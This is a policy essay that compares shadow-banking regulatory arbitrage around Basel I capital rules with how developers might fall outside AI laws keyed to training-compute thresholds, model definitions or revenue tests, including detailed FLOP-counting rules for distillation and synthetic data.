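# Shadow banking lessons for AI rules based on compute, model definitions or named developers

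## How shadow banking grew outside bank rules

Shadow banking is bank-like lending that falls outside the rules and public guarantees that apply to banks. It grew quickly in the United States from the 1980s, was larger than traditional banking by a broad measure in 2007, and largely collapsed during the financial crisis of 2007–09. Economists treat it as the standard example of a wider problem, in which business tends to move from the firms or contracts a rule covers to similar ones it doesn't.

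Lawmakers now face a version of this problem with artificial intelligence. Many rules for the most capable AI models cover a model or developer only if a particular fact, called a trigger, is present. The trigger may be meeting a statutory definition, being named on a list, or using a certain amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (each roughly one addition or multiplication). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The perimeter of such rules is the boundary between what they cover and what they leave out, and migration is the movement of an activity or capability outside that perimeter, whatever the motive.

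### Banks and their capital

Banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw on any day, so a bank whose depositors all come at once cannot pay them even if every loan is sound. Governments guard against such runs with deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, defines shadow banks as financial intermediaries that do three things banks do, but without explicit access to central bank money or public guarantees. They pay for long-term loans with short-term borrowing, turn assets that are hard to sell into claims that are easy to sell, and create claims safer than the loans behind them.

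Supervisors make a bank's owners fund part of its lending themselves as a condition of this protection. Insured depositors have little reason to check what the bank does with their money, and the owners do not bear the whole cost of its failure. The owners' share of the funding is the bank's capital, and the minimum that supervisors set is the capital requirement. Capital is a source of funding for loans, not cash held in reserve. A bank with $100 of loans and $8 of capital has borrowed the other $92, and the loans can lose $8 before anyone who lent to the bank loses money. Capital is an expensive way to fund a loan because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors.

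Goodhart (2008) observed in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that a rule with real effect is likely to put the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, and that business then moves to the firms outside. On this view, some movement of this kind is a sign that the rule is having an effect. In *Border problems*, Goodhart and Lastra (2010) described the border between states as a second porous border, alongside the one between regulated and less regulated firms.

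### One hundred dollars of loans

The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), an agreement among bank supervisors usually called Basel I, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk. Loans to private companies had a weight of 100%, so a bank with $100 of these loans needed $100 × 100% × 8% = $8 of capital.

Suppose the bank now moves the loans to a conduit, a shell company that a bank (its sponsor) sets up and manages solely to hold assets. The conduit pays for the loans by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which are short-term IOUs secured by the loans, mainly to money market funds. The loans typically run for three to five years and the paper for thirty days or less, so the conduit must keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors want to know how they will be repaid if nobody buys the new paper, so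 the bank promises that for the next 364 days it will provide the money to pay off maturing paper in full.

Basel I treated such a promise as an off-balance-sheet commitment. The bank multiplied the amount by a conversion factor, then applied the usual risk weight and 8% capital requirement. The factor was 50% for commitments with an original maturity of more than one year and zero for shorter ones.

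| Form of the bank's exposure to the same $100 of loans | Conversion factor | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's own balance sheet | none | $8.00 |
| Full credit guarantee to the conduit | 100% | $8.00 |
| Liquidity promise of more than one year | 50% | $4.00 |
| Liquidity promise of 364 days, Basel I | 0% | $0.00 |
| Liquidity promise of 364 days, US rule of 2004 | 10% | $0.80 |
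| Liquidity promise of 364 days, Basel II standardised approach | 20% | $1.60 |

Two more days on the promise would have cost the bank $4 of capital. (The saving was a little less than total in practice, because sponsors typically added a credit guarantee over 5% to 10% of a conduit's assets, which would bring the Basel I figure to between 40 and 80 cents.)

The Basle Committee chose the zero for short commitments deliberately. It wrote that it was of great importance to bring all off-balance-sheet activity into the framework, but it also wanted a simple scheme, so it used maturity as a rough proxy for risk. It judged that short commitments generally carried too little risk to matter. That may have been a fair guess for an ordinary company's unused credit line, but it was a bad one for a conduit because of how the commitments were drafted.

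Regulators distinguished a credit guarantee, under which a bank pays whatever has happened to the assets, from a liquidity guarantee, under which it pays only if the assets are not in default. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, showed how banks wrote liquidity guarantees that worked much like credit guarantees. The contracts defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a delinquency rate above a set level, while the commercial paper that funded the assets matured within weeks. A nervous investor could therefore decline to buy again and be repaid in full by the bank before the assets counted as in default. This let banks avoid nearly all the capital requirement while still bearing almost all the risk of the loans.

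This was all public. The rating agency Moody's described the capital saving in a 2003 guide to the market, and in July 2004 the US banking agencies permanently excluded conduit assets from the risk-weighted total in exchange for applying a 10% factor to liquidity guarantees. Tax lawyers would call this avoidance, which means lawfully arranging affairs to stay outside a rule, whereas evasion means breaking the rule or concealing facts from the regulator. The line between them can shift where a court or regulator has power to look past an arrangement's form, but here the regulators had approved the form.

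### August 2007

Outstanding commercial paper issued by conduits doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. By then it was the largest money market instrument in the United States, ahead of Treasury bills at about $940 billion. Commercial banks sponsored roughly three quarters of it. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of paper outstanding, compared with the bank's own core capital of $90.9 billion. Conduits sponsored by Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank, had $12.5 billion outstanding, compared with $1.3 billion of core capital in the bank.

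On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day the interest premium on overnight conduit paper over the federal funds rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. In what amounted to a bank run by fund managers, money market funds stopped renewing their conduit paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

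Sponsors bore most of the losses, and outside investors lost little. Acharya and colleagues traced every conduit through the end of 2008 and found that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 went into default, none of it covered by a liquidity or credit guarantee. The loss totals are estimates because no public data exist on how much the assets lost. At an assumed loss rate of 5%, sponsors of all kinds lost $68 billion, of which commercial banks bore $51.5 billion. At 15%, sponsors lost $204 billion, of which commercial banks bore $154.4 billion. Outside investors lost between about $2 billion and $5 billion. The assumed rates may be conservative, since one large sponsor, State Street, reported figures that imply a loss of over 22%. Bank share prices also reflected this exposure. In the three days around 9 August, a bank with conduit paper equal to its equity lost about 1.1 percentage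 points more of its share value than a comparable bank with none.

In the example, those loss rates mean losing $5 to $15 on the $100 of loans, with no capital behind the promise. Even the full $8 of capital would not have covered a $15 loss. The main effect of requiring it would have been to make the conduit not worth setting up.

At some sponsors, shareholders did not bear all the losses. Sachsen Landesbank could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August, eight days into the run. Westdeutsche Landesbank and ABN Amro, two other large sponsors, followed. In the 2013 version of the New York Fed study *Shadow Banking*, Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues reported that the run on the wider system eased only once official lending facilities and guarantees had entirely replaced the private ones. Public support had been the original reason for regulating banks, and the activity that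 had moved outside bank rules ended up drawing on that support.

### The pattern, and what it depends on

Stripped of its financial detail, the episode has four steps, each with a condition that may or may not hold elsewhere.

1. Regulators key a rule to form. They need something they can observe cheaply, such as a maturity date, and it stands in for the risk they care about.
2. An equivalent exists outside the rule. It has to be a close substitute: a 364-day promise served investors about as well as a bank's own balance sheet.
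3. Activity grows there, provided that the saving exceeds the cost of the detour.
4. The risk returns to the people and institutions that the rule protects.

The risk returned to the banks because of the guarantees. Where conduits gave investors weaker promises, some of the loss stayed outside the banks. About 7.4% of the paper defaulted at conduits that could postpone repayment, and 16.6% did at structured investment vehicles, which also issued longer-term debt with no guarantee.

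Regulators have since slowly narrowed the gap. Under the last of the Basel 3 standards, the standard factor for an undrawn corporate credit line becomes 40% whether the line runs for more or less than a year, according to *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. This ends the favourable treatment of 364-day facilities. The factor for a line that the bank may cancel unconditionally is 10%. On an undrawn $100, the capital requirement is $3.20 for the first kind of line and 80 cents for the second, so the form of a line still affects how much capital the bank needs, though by less than in 1988.

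### Would it have happened anyway?

Activity can grow outside a set of rules without the rules causing that growth. For conduits, however, Acharya and colleagues found unusually good evidence, of several kinds, that bank rules were the cause.

Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but the timing of conduit growth elsewhere also suggests that capital rules mattered. Growth stalled in late 2001, when the US accounting standard-setter responded to the collapse of Enron with a review that could have put conduits back on bank balance sheets. It resumed in late 2004, after the banking agencies had granted their exemption. Structured finance companies and mortgage originators, which had less capital to save, showed no comparable increase in paper with liquidity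 guarantees. If a general credit boom alone had caused the later rise, it should have appeared among these sponsors too.

The banks with the least equity relative to their assets used conduits most. A one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's ratio of equity to total assets was associated with a fall in liquidity-guaranteed paper equal to about 40% of the average. There was no such relation for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved no capital. The official capital ratio, which supervisors watched, had no statistically reliable link with conduit use. Acharya and colleagues had expected a weak link because conduits made that ratio look better, but taken alone the result would fit the opposite hypothesis just as well, so the comparison between the two guarantees is the stronger evidence.

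If shareholders want 5 percentage points more than the riskless rate, holding the full requirement of $8 in capital against $100 of loans costs a bank 40 cents a year. The few banks that published figures earned about 10 cents a year per $100 from their conduits. Under the full requirement, a conduit would therefore have lost about 30 cents, and it is hard to see why anyone would have run one.

But conduits were only part of shadow banking. Pozsar and colleagues put its gross liabilities at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, against around $14 trillion for traditional banks. The gross figure counts some money twice, but the $1.3 trillion of conduit paper would be a small share even without the double counting. The total included Fannie Mae and other housing-finance institutions that the US government had created. It also included what they called a "parallel" banking system, made up of finance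 companies that existed because they were good at specialised lending, such as to airlines with poor credit ratings or car buyers whom banks did not serve. Equal capital charges would have ended most conduits but would not have given banks the finance companies' knowledge of aircraft leases.

If a rule caused an activity to move outside banks, regulators can reverse the move by treating the activity the same in both places. If the activity is outside for other reasons, they must decide whether its risk justifies extending the rules to cover it. Pozsar and colleagues left open whether parallel banks should receive public backing along with controls or face severe restrictions.

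The same question of cause arises with AI, where a large training run is only one way to obtain a capable model. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model and can pass on part of the teacher's ability. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with far less compute than the original training. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, and using more of it can improve the same model's answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its licence counts as open source, so people other than its developer can modify and run it.

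Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for all of these. A small distilled model is cheaper to run whether or not a legal threshold exists, so a model that falls below a compute threshold is weak evidence that its developer was responding to the rule. Stronger evidence would be like that from Spain and Portugal, showing that a practice is common where the rule makes it profitable and absent where it does not. Some firms can also choose where to locate, and Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects competition over AI to make governments and companies trade off the risk of such arbitrage between regimes against the risk of fragmented rules. The risk may also return in a different way than it did in 2007, because a developer, unlike a conduit's sponsor, has not necessarily promised to cover anyone's losses.

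## What brings a model or developer under AI law

Whether a law on advanced AI applies usually depends on how much computation went into the model and how large the company behind it is. The same few thresholds recur across these laws, but the consequences of crossing them vary a good deal.

### The lines now in law

The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. A model belongs in the lower tier if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to judge, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 provide an indicative test. A model usually qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model above that compute threshold must still meet the definition, so one that only transcribes speech is excluded even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

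The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in this tier, though its provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also decide to place a model below that threshold in the tier.

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. The statute, reproduced in full in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts training one intending to pass the threshold, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer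 is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else.

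| Instrument | Compute line | Size test | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indication only) | None | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Duties since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025 |
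| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Release report; large developers publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | As California, plus filings on ownership | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Enacted; takes effect in stages, 2027 and 2028 |
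| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | $50 million revenue for any duty | As California, plus audits by licensed verifiers | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, for two upper tiers | Release and incident reports; then framework and audit; then licensed verifier | Introduced; since revised |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the EU's upper threshold and half the threshold in the three US state laws. Its provider would have to evaluate it for systemic risk under EU law but would have no obligations for it under the state laws.

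### What the size test decides

In California, the revenue test separates two very different sets of duties. A developer that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases the model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it need not include a risk assessment. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident).

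A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments at each release and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. A developer with $499 million of revenue is exempt from these additional duties, however capable its model is.

Illinois goes further with large developers. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The framework and audit duties start a year later.

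The size test has already changed once in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million of revenue. A well-funded lab with no sales could have trained the most powerful model in the world without having any duties under the draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the pair introduced in July, has no revenue floor for its basic duties. Its two upper tiers depend on both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending, and a very large one has more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending.

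The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) welcomed this as a way to cover labs with modest revenue and high spending. It does cover such labs if they have some sales, but the bill requires both conditions, so a lab that has spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still owe only the basic duties. The spending test also excludes some companies that state laws would cover. Suppose a retailer with $80 billion in yearly revenue spends $300 million over three years on a single model above 10^26 operations. It would be a large frontier developer in California, but the federal bill would not cover it.

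Summaries of the bill blur these points. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Franklin described coverage as tied to substantial investment in AI research and development, which is true only of the upper tiers. Summaries also leave out an oddity in how the bill defines an affiliate. California counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer directly or indirectly. The U.S. House bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so read literally, a parent that owns its AI lab directly is not an affiliate and its revenue does not count. This is presumably a drafting error, but it could change a developer's tier.

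LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan has since put forward a revised version, which Obernolte has not so far joined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The state laws mostly require a developer that crosses a trigger to publish information. If Congress passes one of these bills, the developer might also have to hold back a product, so it would have a much stronger incentive to stay under the trigger.

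### Two earlier attempts

The 10^26 threshold goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California legislators first tried to attach heavier duties to the number, and they paired it with a price. Under AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two tests coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1:

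10^26 operations × $1 per 10^18 operations = $10^8, or $100 million.

If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer would need 2 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The effective compute threshold would therefore have risen as computing became cheaper, without anyone deciding that larger models had become safe. The bill also applied to people who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

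California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to shut it down fully, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a compute threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

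### A cheap first filter

Testing whether a model is dangerous takes specialists, access and time, and cannot be done before the model exists. A compute threshold spares regulators from testing every model. The developer calculates from its planned hardware and running time how many operations a training run will take (which operations to count is a separate question), compares the total with the threshold, and knows before training starts whether the law will apply.

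A compute threshold this crude misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones. EU law has a remedy for each error. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not belong in the upper tier, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed. SB 53 has neither remedy, and in this respect it is closer to Basel I's treatment of 364-day promises.

California's legislators set out what they want from a trigger. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Besides similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested parties, it must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on early notice and tolerably on simplicity and verification. Revenue is also simple,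 but it lags behind a company's growth. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

### The argument over compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for regulating models by the compute used to train them. More compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can measure compute and know it in advance, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help check it. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer that cuts its training compute gets a worse model if nothing else changes.

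The comparison with banks favours AI law most on that last point. Shortening a liquidity promise from 366 days to 364 cost a bank almost nothing, whereas a developer that cuts training from 2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 gives up more than half of it.

The condition "if nothing else changes" is the problem. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Better data and methods can replace compute, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that add little to the total compute used in training. Hooker also criticizes governments for giving little justification for the numbers they chose, and points out that no model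 in use when the executive order appeared had reached its threshold.

Defenders can answer the last complaint fairly easily, since the order was meant as a precaution about future models. The point about efficiency is harder to answer. One reply is that new abilities still tend to appear first in the largest training runs, even if smaller models match them a year or two later, and that legislators can move the line. A compute line may therefore work well for a regulator who wants early warning of a new ability, because the first model to have it is probably large. It is less suited to controlling every model with that ability, since it will miss more and more of them as the methods spread.

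*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) treats compute as the most attractive threshold based on cost, but favors combining it with other measures, such as a model's capabilities or its effects once in use. It also cautions against thresholds based on general characteristics of the developer, because these can miss a small company with a powerful model. Compute is known at the start, while capabilities and effects become visible only late, so regulators have good reason to look at compute first and add the other measures later.

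Heim and Koessler also propose compute only as an initial filter, with closer evaluation of the model to decide which safeguards it needs. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. The EU's arrangement fits both positions better than California's does. California's legislators combined compute with a second measure, but they chose revenue, the kind of measure the working group distrusted. A mistake about which models or developers are covered does little harm while the duties consist mainly of disclosure, but it would do much more under a law that let officials block a release.

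### What a developer could change

The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are triggers based on training compute. A developer falls outside them by using less training compute, or by getting capability from a source that adds little to the total, such as distillation or extra inference compute. The EU's 10^23 figure is only evidence of whether a model meets a definition, so training with slightly less compute would not reliably take a model out of the lower tier.

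Some AI laws cover only models that meet a definition, such as "general-purpose AI model" or "foundation model", so a developer can avoid them by building a narrower model. A model trained only on protein sequences is probably not a foundation model under SB 53, however much compute its training used, because the statute's definition requires a broad data set. Executive Order 14110 had a separate compute threshold for such models, but the state laws have no equivalent.

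The revenue and spending tests are also definitions, but of the developer rather than the model. A company can stay below them by remaining small, and a lab can do so by remaining independent of a larger company. Splitting a business into subsidiaries does not help in California, because the state counts the combined revenue of everyone under common control. However, a lab can take a large company's money without having that company's revenue counted, provided the company does not control it.

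Designation by the European Commission is the only trigger in the table that works by naming a party. To undo it, a provider has to persuade the Commission rather than change a number, and the Commission will consider a request for reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision. Voluntary commitments also apply to named developers, but a developer can stay outside them by not signing.

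## How training compute is counted

A developer must decide which operations to count before it can compare a model with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers this over several pages, while California's rule is one sentence long. The two can give totals for the same model that differ by a factor of more than ten.

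### Two estimates of one training run

One way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips N by the time L for which they ran (in seconds), their peak speed H (in operations per second) and their utilisation U, which is the share of peak speed that they achieved on average:

C = N × L × H × U

The other way starts from the model's design. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running it over one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This is a forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. With P parameters and D training tokens, that gives

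C ≈ 6 × P × D

Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's upper threshold and below California's. The hardware formula gives the same answer if the developer used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, for 66 days at 40% utilisation:

16,000 × (5.7 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

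Utilisation is the hardest of these inputs to determine. The Commission assumed 50% in its examples, and at that rate the same 66 days would come to 4.5 × 10^25. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, used the Commission's hardware formula, with utilisation measured on the small model and applied to the large one.

The design formula works for dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it has 1 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion per token, counting all of them would overstate training compute twentyfold. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft for public comment, defined P as the parameters active in each pass. The final annex defines P as all the parameters but offers the formula only for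 some dense models.

D is the number of training tokens, counting a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the annex has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as 10 trillion tokens.

### What the Commission includes

The AI Act's upper threshold is based on "cumulative" computation. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law, extends this to activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In the annex, the European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

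The general rule applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 figure, which helps to identify general-purpose models, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters, so one model can have two official totals.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the public cannot access it, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for material the provider later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

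Providers must also count the compute used to train any parameters they reuse. Suppose a developer trains three models separately, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, and averages their parameters to make a fourth. The averaging takes almost no compute, but the new model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The annex lets providers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data;
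- purely diagnostic work, such as safety evaluations;
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the parent model used in distillation;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The exclusion for research is large. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* describes the final run as the last step in a long process that includes experiments at various scales and models the company never releases. Compute from a failed training run counts toward the total if engineers carry its parameters into the final model, but not if they only learn from the failure.

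The exclusion for auxiliary models covers training a reward model but does not mention running one. *Thomson* describes 32 chips set aside to score answers throughout each stage of reinforcement learning, and counts them as a separate block of hardware. Counting them seems right under the general rule, since the scores shape what the model learns.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that distills a model counts the compute used to generate the student's training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), however, states that a distilled version must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. That reading is hard to reconcile with the list of exclusions in the guidelines' annex.

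The firm may have had in mind another passage of the guidelines, which treats a provider's later work on a model, after its large pre-training run, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The guidelines also mention distillation as one technique that makes models hard to tell apart. On that reading, a student distilled from a company's own systemic-risk model could share the teacher's status without anyone adding up their FLOP. A student that is itself trained on 10 trillion tokens looks more like a new model, though, and the consultation draft would have treated another large pre-training run by the same company as creating one. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

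Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The consultation draft was stricter, accepting approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from an association of large AI companies, used the same limit. With a 30% margin, a provider could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25. The margin covers honest uncertainty, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 cannot subtract 30% and call the model exempt.

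### California's one sentence

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the training compute total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute has no rule on synthetic data, distillation or the permitted error.

The word "include" leaves some room for a state lawyer to argue that generating a model's training data is part of the computing used to train it, but the more natural reading is that the legislature meant work on the model itself. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the scores they receive. Under the more natural reading, the computing used to write those answers seems to count, but oddly, it probably wouldn't if a separate teacher model had written the same answers beforehand.

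California also treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26, but the second company has used only a fifth of the threshold amount and is arguably not a frontier developer. The EU annex counts reused parameters regardless of who trained them, although a company that modifies someone else's model faces a separate test based on a third of the original compute.

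The statute counts both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU threshold mentions only floating-point ones. The difference would matter if developers moved much of their training to integer arithmetic.

### One student, several totals

Now take a dense student model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its own training takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

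which is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. Suppose that a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters wrote all 10 trillion tokens. Writing needs only forward passes, so the multiplier is 2:

2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the teacher itself trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took another 1.2 × 10^26.

| Counting rule and facts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
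|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training only (the likelier reading of SB 53) | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| EU annex, private text, all of it used once | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| EU annex, private text, developer discards half of what the teacher writes | 4.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| EU annex, 2.5 trillion private tokens, each used four times | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| EU annex, publicly accessible text | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
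| Everything, including the teacher's training | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The student's size and length of training are the same in every row. In the fourth row, its total falls below the EU threshold because the student's training compute includes every repetition of the text, but the teacher generated the text only once. In the fifth, the teacher used as much compute as in the second, and the only difference is that outsiders can obtain the text.

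If the teacher generates all the training tokens and the student uses each one once, the ratio of generation compute to training compute is the teacher's active parameters divided by three times the student's. That ratio is about 11 here, but it is probably far lower in most real cases. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, puts synthetic data at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, and describes even that model as a relatively extreme example. At that proportion, the student's total would rise only from 1.8 × 10^24 to about 2.3 × 10^24. The synthetic data rule most affects small models trained mainly on text generated by a very large one.

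In one form of distillation, the teacher model processes existing text rather than generating new text, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The student model learns to match those probabilities. The teacher's forward passes take about as much compute as generating the same amount of text. The annex's paragraph on synthetic data does not mention this case, though the general rule appears to cover it.

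### Should the teacher's training count?

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should count everything they spend upstream of the final system, because a narrow count gives companies a reason to move work into stages it leaves out. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3.

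Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free, much as the Commission exempts public synthetic data. They note that a developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished component and then building on it. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before development began. The EU annex has no such exception.

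*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), written before the annex appeared, proposes two options that avoid adding up the teacher's compute. The first is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. With a teacher at 1.2 × 10^26, the student in the example would be covered in both the EU and the United States. The second is to lower the threshold about tenfold for models that learned from another model, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. At 1.8 × 10^24, the same student would be covered in the EU but exempt in the United States.

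The factor of ten is a rough estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos based it on cases ranging from a student model 40% smaller than its teacher to one trained with a fiftieth of the compute. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

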